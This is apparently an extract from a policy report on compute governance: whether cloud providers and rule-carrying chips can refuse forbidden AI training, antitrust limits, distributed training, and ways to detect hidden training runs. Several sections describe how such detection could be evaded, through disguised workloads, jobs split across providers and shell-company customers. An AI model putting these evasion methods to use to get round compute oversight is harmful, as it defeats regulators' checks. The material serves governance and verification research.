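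Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had also sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national-security work. Later that month, according to Capital Brief, Nvidia said that some Chinese customers had received American licences but that it had shipped no H20s under them. Nvidia left the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter, although it thought it could earn $2 billion to $5 billion from H20s if geopolitical problems eased.

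The missing shipments don't prove that buyers feared a backdoor, because Nvidia also faced uncertainty in Washington. American officials expected 15% of the revenue from these sales but had not yet published a regulation requiring it.

The case of the more powerful H200 suggests that industrial policy also mattered a great deal. A lawyer quoted in a Lithuanian report, tv3.lt's *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai*, said that Chinese authorities had steered technology companies away from buying the chip since January 2026. The first deliveries under case-by-case Chinese import licences came in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

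By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which gives these figures from Reuters, links the restrictions to Beijing's wish to promote domestic processors. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the waiting chips equalled more than half of the AI compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

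Chinese companies evidently still wanted the hardware, since they bought $2.4 billion of licensed Nvidia chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Security fears may have reduced Chinese purchases, but nobody has separated their effect from the effects of support for local chipmakers and American conditions on the sales. At the least, the American tracking proposals gave Beijing a public argument against buying the chips.

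Aarne and Petrie take such distrust seriously. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they expect some states to accept only a design they helped create.

If rival blocs couldn't work together on one design, each could build its own guarantee processor. Everything leaving the AI chip would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc might also add its own protective enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suppose, for illustration, that this would raise the security measures from 5% to 10% of the system's cost.

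Two processors would make it harder for either bloc to leak data secretly or permit forbidden work, but they would not remove the fear of a shutdown. A processor with a hidden instruction to disagree with its partner could still lock the chip if the processor's designer found a way to trigger the instruction.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors sampled one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. For the 4,000 chips in the earlier example, the chance would be 98%. Sampling is much less likely to catch a few altered chips, and one may be enough to steal a model. It also can't reveal a flaw in the design that every chip shares, so both sides would have to examine the design first.

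### When providers refuse together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors not to deal with somebody is a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and judge others under the "rule of reason", by examining their actual effect on competition.

In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop accused a larger neighbour of getting manufacturers and distributors to agree not to supply it. The Supreme Court held that such an agreement, if proved, was illegal even though the public would hardly notice the loss of one shop. Later decisions narrowed the automatic ban on such agreements. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) generally reserved it for groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs.

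If Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have 61% of cloud revenue, agreed to turn away the 4,000-chip customer, a court could well treat the agreement as a boycott that is illegal without further inquiry. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so the customer might be a competitor, and the agreement would cut off an input it needed.

Under the rule of reason, the providers would still have trouble defending their agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because courts applying the rule of reason do not consider whether competition itself is bad for the public. The providers would have to show that their agreement helped competition, which is different from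 showing that the training run was dangerous.

A provider acting alone has much more freedom. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company with no intention of creating or maintaining a monopoly may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse them. Google could publish its rule, and if Amazon later decided independently to copy it, that alone would not prove an agreement.

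The companies would have to be careful about how they encouraged each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each for the same restrictions. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had conspired. An open letter from Google asking its rivals to refuse the same customers would carry a similar risk.

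Antitrust law also affects how refusal could spread. If Microsoft alone rented only from neoclouds that refused forbidden training jobs, *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) suggests that a court would apply the rule of reason, since the automatic ban on group boycotts requires an agreement among competitors. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google jointly cut off a neocloud for taking such a job, the case would look much more like *Klor's*, so the ban would be more likely to apply. Joint pressure would deter neoclouds more strongly but would be easier to challenge in court.

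A dominant supplier has less freedom to refuse customers when the refusal protects its own market position. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), a newspaper broke the law by refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. Nvidia would therefore take less legal risk by refusing to supply operators that accept forbidden work than by refusing those that buy from AMD.

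A government mandate removes most of this objection. Providers that each turn away a customer because export law requires it don't need an agreement among themselves. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't give them the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law just because officials knew of their price-raising programme or tacitly approved it.

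Congress can also let companies coordinate without ordering them to. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve a voluntary agreement, and companies that follow it have a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 for scarce medical supplies. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction between compulsion and encouragement in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997). It held that the competition rules don't apply to conduct that national law requires, but can apply if the law leaves companies room to compete.

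### Buyers who stay away

A mistaken objection can still weaken a control. Buyers who believe the US government could shut down their chips may keep older ones or turn to China's growing chip industry, and either choice means fewer chips enforce the rule.

The buyers who avoid chips that can refuse certain training runs will probably include a disproportionate share of those planning such runs. A company that runs weather forecasts loses little by accepting the chips. Even if nine in ten buyers accepted the controls, the remaining tenth could therefore account for most of the forbidden work.

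## Whether refused work can go elsewhere

An H100 does the same calculations whoever owns it, so a customer that one provider turns away can rent from another. If the second provider's chips are all busy, whoever was using them can move to the provider that refused, which frees them for the new customer. If that happens, the refused work still gets done, and the refusal only changes which provider each customer uses.

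### One hundred interchangeable units

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, all equally good and all in use. Forbidden work uses 2 units and permitted work uses the other 98. Providers with 30 units then start refusing forbidden work.

A forbidden customer that loses its 2 units offers slightly more than the going price to the other providers, which have 70 units between them, and gets 2 units from them. The permitted customers it displaces move to the 2 units that the refusing providers have free. All 100 units are busy again, so the refusing providers haven't lost any revenue and can easily keep up their policy, but the policy hasn't stopped any of the forbidden work.

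The outcome is the same if the refusers hold 60 units or 90. At 98, the accepting providers have 2 units left, and forbidden work fills both. Refusal reduces forbidden work only when the refusers hold more than 98 units. At 99, it stops half the forbidden work and leaves one of the refusers' units idle, because there are only 98 units of permitted work.

Smaller forbidden jobs are harder to stop by refusal. The 4,000-chip job would have occupied one five-thousandth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the refusers would have needed more than 99.98% of it. The share they need also rises as total compute grows. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a job that needs 2% of the world's AI compute today will need about 0.6% next year, and refusers would then have to hold more than 99.4% to stop it.

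Rules against particular customers usually resemble this case. The American limit on remote access, about 760 H100s, covers orders that a great many operators could fill, and so does a rule against training a small model for a dangerous purpose. The US government responds by binding nearly everyone through the supply of chips. American companies provide 97% of new supply, but the other 3% would still be enough for the 2 units in the example.

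In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department on its export rules, Heim and Egan (2023) expected a blanket ban on renting compute to Chinese customers to shift demand to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own capabilities. They preferred identity checks on customers above a compute threshold, with refusal only for organisations of particular concern, partly because a provider can cut off rented compute at any time but nobody can recall a chip once it is sold. A provider that refuses a customer also can no longer see what that customer does next.

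### A job that only four owners can take

In a variant of this example, the forbidden job still needs 2 units, but they must be in a single linked cluster, and only four owners have a cluster that large. Together, these four hold 40 of the 100 units.

If all four refuse, the job can't run, because the other 60 units, even if some are idle, sit in clusters that are too small. A group with well under half of all compute can therefore prevent the work completely, but only if every member refuses. If one of the four accepts, the job runs there, and the customers it displaces move to the other three.

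Two units in a hundred is a realistic size for such a cluster. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest data centres in December 2025 had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, less than 2% of the world's AI compute.

Rules on very large training runs come closest to this case, if the threshold is high enough. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need:

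| Training compute | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU AI Act's threshold) | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (the threshold in a 2023 American executive order) | 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 |

Only the last of these would have filled one of the largest data centres at the end of 2025. Ordinary rented compute is already enough to reach the EU's threshold. The American order of October 2023 also required companies to report very large clusters, which according to Ansari meant those above 10²⁰ operations a second with fast links between the machines. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so the rule covered few owners. It required only reporting, however, and a second order revoked it in January 2025.

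### Training across distant sites

The four owners can block the job only as long as it needs a single cluster. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step and wait for one another, so a slow connection makes training impractical. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), would take 5,000 years this way over home internet connections.

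A method called DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, avoids most of the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, before the sites combine their changes. The sites exchange far less data this way, and the model is only slightly worse.

The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If the 4,000-chip customer had to spread its job over eight providers, it could rent 6,000 chips or keep its 4,000 for four and a half months. At the same rate, the 290,000-chip run in the table could be split across eight sites with about 54,000 H100s each. More than four companies probably have a site that large. But nobody has published a run across separate sites at close to that scale,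 so the loss could be larger.

Most current work of this kind doesn't add to the number of possible hosts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a hyperscaler that trains across several of its own clusters from a community that trains a model over the internet. The latest version of Google's method, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), is an example of the first. Each cluster works at its own pace, and a central program collects updates from whichever clusters are ready, so a breakdown in one doesn't stop the others. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that failed at realistic rates, dividing the chips into 16 groups instead of keeping them in one raised the share of their time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%.

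*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training in one data centre. But Google would own every site in such a run and could refuse it as easily as a run in one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which would use about thirty times the power that xAI's Colossus data centre used at the time. Few companies could host a run that large, even split across sites, and Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first.

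Community training would be harder for providers to block, because anyone with a suitable machine can join, but it is still very small. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind at the time, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one that relied mostly on consumer GPUs. The compute figures below use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text.

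| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Lidin and colleagues |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | Avraham and colleagues |

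The 4,000 chips in the running example could do all the training for Covenant-72B in three and a half days. Training Pluralis-8B took 330 contributors' machines 40 days, and about 20 H100s could have done it in the same time. Covenant-72B is a respectable model for its size, but it is roughly comparable to Meta's Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Llama's 65.6%, and somewhat lower than Llama on several other tests.

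In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts the trends will continue. Folding@home, which simulates proteins and is the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supported a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but well below the frontier.

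Community runs depend on a few companies too. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Participants exchanged their updates through storage from the internet company Cloudflare, which could have refused them even if it owned no AI chips, although they could presumably have found storage elsewhere. In Agora, a program called the Authorizer controls which machines may join. Its operator, Pluralis Research, could turn a contributor away, but the code is public and somebody else could start another run.

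Epoch AI concludes that community training limits which models a government can regulate through large data centres. The smaller a forbidden model is, the less the regulator can rely on controlling large clusters to stop it. Further training of an already published model is even easier to spread across separate machines. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and the machines didn't have to act as one cluster. That kind of work can run on interchangeable units, even if few companies could have trained the original model.

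### A rejected block and a refused job

In Bitcoin, even a small miner that refuses a transaction can put other miners' rewards at risk through the feather-forking threat described earlier. In a market for interchangeable compute, a provider that accepts a job loses nothing when others refuse it, even if the refusers hold nine-tenths of the units.

A block is worthless if other miners reject it, but a trained model is a file that runs equally well on any suitable chips, even if Google disapproves of how it was trained.

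Providers that refuse the work could move closer to the Bitcoin case by also refusing to run any model trained in breach of the rule. The model would then be harder to sell, which could hurt a company with a popular chatbot, because it needs a great deal of compute to answer its users. But answering users rarely takes thousands of linked chips, so the company could spread the work over whichever providers accept it. An intelligence service that wanted the model only for its own analysts might need very little compute to run it.

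### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, is a real case of refusal by a provider. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

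Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, gives the grounds in a message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and its business records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft did not look at the unit's data. The outside inquiry reached the same findings, also without looking at the data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*.

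The Israeli military unit had probably moved its data before Microsoft acted. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a *Guardian* report in the Irish Examiner, says the unit appears to have moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Transferring that much data over a link of 100 gigabits a second would take about a week. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

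This is roughly what one would expect from the hundred units, except that the customer left before the provider refused, presumably because of the publicity. The evidence doesn't show that the work resumed. Amazon has not confirmed that it took the data, and a copy of the recordings is of limited use until somebody rebuilds the tools for searching them. The case is also poor evidence about AI training, because storing and analysing phone calls doesn't require one of the few very large clusters.

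The refusal deprived the unit of Azure's large-scale processing and AI analysis tools, and Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) predicted that moving to another provider would take time. But Microsoft remained an important supplier to the Israeli military. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that it had disabled only a small part of its services, and for only one unit. Smith said the decision was about what Microsoft itself would supply, and by that standard it can succeed even if Amazon takes over all the work.

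### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to allow certain uses by a much more important customer, the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using any technology it bought for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

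The Pentagon could simply have chosen another developer. Instead, in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and threatened a contract worth up to $200 million.

The courts have since disagreed about it. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different rule (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work.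 Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

Taleb's minority rule worked against Anthropic here, because the Pentagon was the buyer that insisted. Contractors that had no complaint about Anthropic had to choose between Claude and their defence work. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the restrictions it builds into Claude gave the Pentagon reasonable grounds to fear that the model would fail at authorised tasks. A cloud provider that reserved the right to switch off military work could face the same argument.

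The dispute, however, is limited evidence about refused work. Anthropic withheld particular uses of a model, and the Pentagon kept whatever AI chips it could already use. Whether the two uses can go elsewhere depends on what other developers will allow and how good their models are, which neither court had to decide. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes the California ruling but thinks people's privacy shouldn't depend on which companies happen to refuse, and wants Congress to legislate.

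### Delay, price and the cost of moving

Refusal can still hurt a customer who eventually finds another provider. In the example of the hundred units, the forbidden customer found 2 units immediately. Suppose instead that every customer has a one-year contract and that the contracts expire evenly through the year. The forbidden customer can then take over a unit only when a contract with an accepting provider expires. The table shows the case where it gets every such unit.

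| Units held by refusers | Forbidden work prevented | Time to get the units that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 10 days |
| 90 | None | 2.4 months |
| 96 | None | 6 months |
| 98 | None | 12 months |
| 99 | Half | 12 months |

Thirty refusing units make almost no difference, but 96 could delay the customer by half a year. How much a delay matters depends on the customer. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing about 5-fold a year, so if a company is racing to match the leaders, a three-month delay would make its planned run a third smaller relative to theirs. A customer who needs one particular model, regardless of what others have by then, can wait.

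Providers that accept the work can also charge more when they know the customer has few alternatives. If an H100 rented for $3 an hour, the 4,000-chip job would cost about $26 million, and a 20% premium would add $5 million. That might stop a start-up but is unlikely to stop a government. Refusers may also change their minds if the premium is high, and in the four-owner case the job can go ahead if just one of them does.

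How hard it is to move depends on what the customer rents. A company that rents only Nvidia chips and runs its own software on them can move wherever there are enough of the same chips. One that wrote its software for Google's TPUs, or built its system around a provider's own AI tools as Unit 8200 did, has much more to redo.

Developers already plan for training runs to be interrupted. Meta's run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Avraham and colleagues cite this in explaining why developers save their progress so often. If a provider cut off a run halfway, a customer with its own copy of the latest save would lose only a few hours of work, plus the time it took to find another cluster. If the only copy were on the provider's machines, the customer could lose the entire run. Unit 8200 had apparently moved its data out before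 Microsoft acted, and a developer that expected a refusal could do the same with its saved model.

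## Whether forbidden work can be recognised

Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 only after a newspaper reported what the unit was storing. A provider can't count on such reports, so it needs its own way to tell forbidden work from permitted work. How hard this is depends on whether the rule concerns the customer's identity, the location of the chips, the quantity of work or its content.

The difficulty rises in roughly that order if the customer is honest. Quantity may be easier to establish than identity if the customer is dishonest, because it can give a false name quite easily but can hardly change the number of chips on its bill.

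### What a provider already sees

The table is based on the survey of providers' data in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which drew partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

| What the provider can see | What it indicates | What a dishonest customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who and where the customer is | Falsify much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most compute the job could have used | Very little |
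| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Change the pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The type of job, and a better compute estimate | Change the pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and model | What the work is for | Keep it private, since providers don't normally look |

Providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. Nearly all customers use too little compute to fall under a rule on large training runs, so a provider would have to examine only a few closely.

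### Knowing the customer

Banks have to verify who their clients are, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for compute providers, limited to customers whose total compute exceeds a threshold. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers that matched the government's description of a high-risk organisation.

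A new shell company with a clean record will pass any check that covers only the company's name. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore suggests borrowing the more thorough checks that banks run on risky clients. These can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer (the beneficial owner). A cloud provider has none of an export investigator's legal powers, but it can require documents before it provides any compute.

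Forbidden work is also harder to recognise when it comes through a reseller, because the provider has to rely on the reseller to check the final customer. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that foreign resellers of American cloud services should also run customer identification programmes, and the November 2026 export rule requires operators to ask about their customers' customers.

Nobody performs these checks on a developer that owns its chips. A provider with a large stake in a developer may have a reason to help it hide a forbidden run. A company can also pass every identity check and still train a forbidden model.

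### Estimating the compute

A provider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying four numbers:

compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the 4,000-chip job comes to:

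4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider knows everything here except the utilisation, which determines whether the job exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It does if utilisation is above about 32%. A higher threshold would be easier to apply. Even at 100% utilisation, which no real training run reaches, the job would use 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twice that if the customer used 8-bit numbers, so the provider could be sure that it stayed below 10²⁶ without knowing anything else about it.

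*Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used in this report, the same calculation gives about 38,000. A usage rule should therefore specify which peak speed and utilisation to assume, or honest providers will reach different answers about the same job.

A provider can also measure utilisation from the chips' own counters or memory traffic. This gives a better estimate of the total work, but it is still an upper limit on the work done for the model in question, because some of the total may be unrelated to that model.

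### Work divided among providers

If the customer divided the job equally among ten providers, each would count about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer into small sums to avoid a report, and argues that providers could detect such splitting by pooling their records.

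Each provider would first sort its jobs by total compute, speed and the capacity of the links between machines. It would class a job that exceeds all three thresholds as training, and a job that exceeds any one of them as potentially training. The suggested threshold for total compute is 10²⁴ operations when the legal limit is 10²⁶, because any job may be a piece of a larger one. Providers would therefore record all ten pieces in the example.

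A central body would then add up each customer's jobs, both those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total was too large, somebody would inspect the work. The reports could use customer identifiers instead of names to protect privacy.

Seferis and Fist support this with an analysis of possible cases, not a trial on real records. They say the method would fail in one case, when the pieces train almost independently and exchange very little data. Progress in training across distant sites makes that case more likely. The sums also depend on the identity checks, because ten shell companies with one owner would be counted as ten customers until someone connected them.

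The larger difficulty for a refusing minority is that its members can pool only their own records. If three of the ten providers took part, they would see less than a third of the job. They would also need legal advice on sharing those records, and Egan and Heim want the American government to publish guidance on what providers may share under antitrust law.

### Telling training from inference

In an ordinary large training run, the chips exchange results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. A chatbot service handles a changing mix of requests, so its power use is less regular. It also exchanges more data with the internet.

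*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether routine readings from Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, are enough to recognise training. The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 421 runs of disguised training. Its classifier, a program that sorts jobs by type, was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. It caught only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several chips, but those tests used no more than eight chips.

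These readings work for a provider monitoring a customer, because the customer doesn't control the system that collects them. A regulator monitoring a provider can't trust them in the same way, because the provider could forge them or replay old ones.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements with a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Five seconds of data were enough to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The methods they tried for disguising the work slowed training by 28% to 69%.

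A meter on a whole data centre would be easier for an inspector to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings exposed 87% of the runs that used it. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93% more compute to train an equally good model. However, some kinds of inference and other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the detector, and nobody has checked the simulation against a real data centre.

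Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that it would be difficult to classify workloads by their power use if a well-resourced state was trying to disguise them. The later experiments suggest that disguising a workload takes a lot of resources, which will deter a company more than an intelligence service.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in making training impractical, so that nobody has to recognise it. Groups of perhaps 128 chips would have fast links among themselves but very slow links to everything else. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow link, but a full update for a model with 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is about 1.3 terabytes and would take some 30 hours at 100 megabits a second. This limit would also obstruct permitted training, and methods that exchange updates less often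 would weaken it.

Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference could stop being a reliable boundary for rules as developers get more out of inference and out of adapting existing models. The 800 machines that generated practice answers for INTELLECT-2 were doing inference, but the purpose was to train a model.

### False refusals and missed violations

An accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if forbidden work is rare. In this invented example, customers declare 10,000 jobs as inference, but 10 of them are disguised training runs that the rules forbid.

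| How the provider decides | Forbidden jobs refused | Forbidden jobs missed | Honest jobs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting: flags 99% of forbidden jobs and 3% of honest ones | 10 | 0 | 300 |
| Cautious setting: flags 70% and 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sensitive setting, then a review that clears 95% of flagged honest jobs and 10% of flagged forbidden ones | 9 | 1 | 15 |

With the sensitive setting, only about 3% of the refused jobs are forbidden. Compared with the cautious setting, it stops three more forbidden jobs but refuses 290 more permitted ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a forbidden job is at least about 97 times as bad as refusing a permitted one.

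Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose the sensitive setting, and a provider with customers to lose to choose the one that raises fewer false alarms. Seferis and Fist also prefer false alarms to missed cases, but they assume an alarm leads to an inspection. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

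The review in the last row makes a large difference, because a provider can ask the customer to explain before refusing, and a chip that acts on its own readings can't. Chip-level refusal based on a classifier would therefore need a much lower rate of false alarms, or someone customers could appeal to.

### What a chip could certify

None of these readings would show whether a model learned from pathogen data. The provider could read the customer's files, but *Governing Through the Cloud* considers that unacceptable except where the law compels it or the customer agrees. A workload certificate, a signed statement from the chip about the job it ran, could supply some of the missing information. The H100 and some other recent processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can keep code and data hidden from the provider. A certificate could work like this:

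1. The customer loads its program and data into the protected area.
2. The chip calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each, runs the job and calculates a hash of the finished model.
3. The chip signs a certificate that contains the hashes and perhaps a count of operations.
4. The provider checks the signature and compares the program's hash with those of approved programs. It can also ask for a safety test in the protected area, where the model's hash shows that the test used the right model.

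A compliance-locked chip, unlike one with a basic operating licence, would run a job only if it could verify that the job met the rule.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of evidence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: security features on the chip, devices that read the traffic between chips, outside sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that the technical layers will still be possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes need no new technology.

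Identifying models and data is still largely an unsolved problem. A hash can prove that two files are identical, but it doesn't reveal what they contain, and the smallest change to a data set produces a different hash. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to verify a job's code, or where its model and data are, when somebody has deliberately obscured them. Inspectors also need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Even a test on the right model may miss a danger because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, the science of testing models is at an early stage.

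They also describe a way to limit what could be hidden. A data centre declares all its jobs, and inspectors repeat a sample of them on a cluster that both sides trust, then work out how many chip-hours remain unexplained. The 4,000 chips provide about 8.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the declared jobs accounted for 95% of them, the remaining 5% could produce at most 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 16-bit numbers. That would rule out a hidden run above the EU's threshold but leave plenty of compute for a small, dangerous model.

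### Rules that a refuser could apply today

A provider could already refuse named customers and, for large orders, companies that those customers own, though it would miss some well-hidden owners. It could enforce a rule about where its own chips are, because it runs the buildings. It could also enforce a cap on the compute a job uses on its own chips, if the rule specifies the assumptions for estimating compute and the threshold isn't too close to the job's likely size. A cap on a customer's total across several providers couldn't be enforced until providers share records.

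A ban on large-scale training is workable if providers question customers about suspicious patterns before refusing the work. Current evidence doesn't support letting a chip refuse work on its own.

Providers can put rules about content in their contracts, but they can't routinely check whether customers follow them. They would have to rely on what customers declare and on outside information, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

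## Whether a rule can spread from one chip to another

Providers that refuse forbidden work can deter a provider that accepts it only by withholding something that provider needs, which might include access to other chips. Manufacturers could design rule-carrying chips (AI chips with a working mechanism for chip-level refusal) to exchange data only with one another. Anyone who wanted to use other chips alongside rule-carrying ones would then have a reason to switch entirely to rule-carrying chips.

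### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs in which chips refuse to link up. Both are meant to limit cluster size, and any pressure on the owners of other chips would be a side effect.

A fixed set is a pre-arranged pod of chips with very slow connections to anything outside, like the groups of 128 that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The chips check for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they detect any.

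With pods of 128 chips, the customer who wants 4,000 for a training run would get about 31 pods that can't work together at full speed. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, one pod would do about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three months and would need six years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

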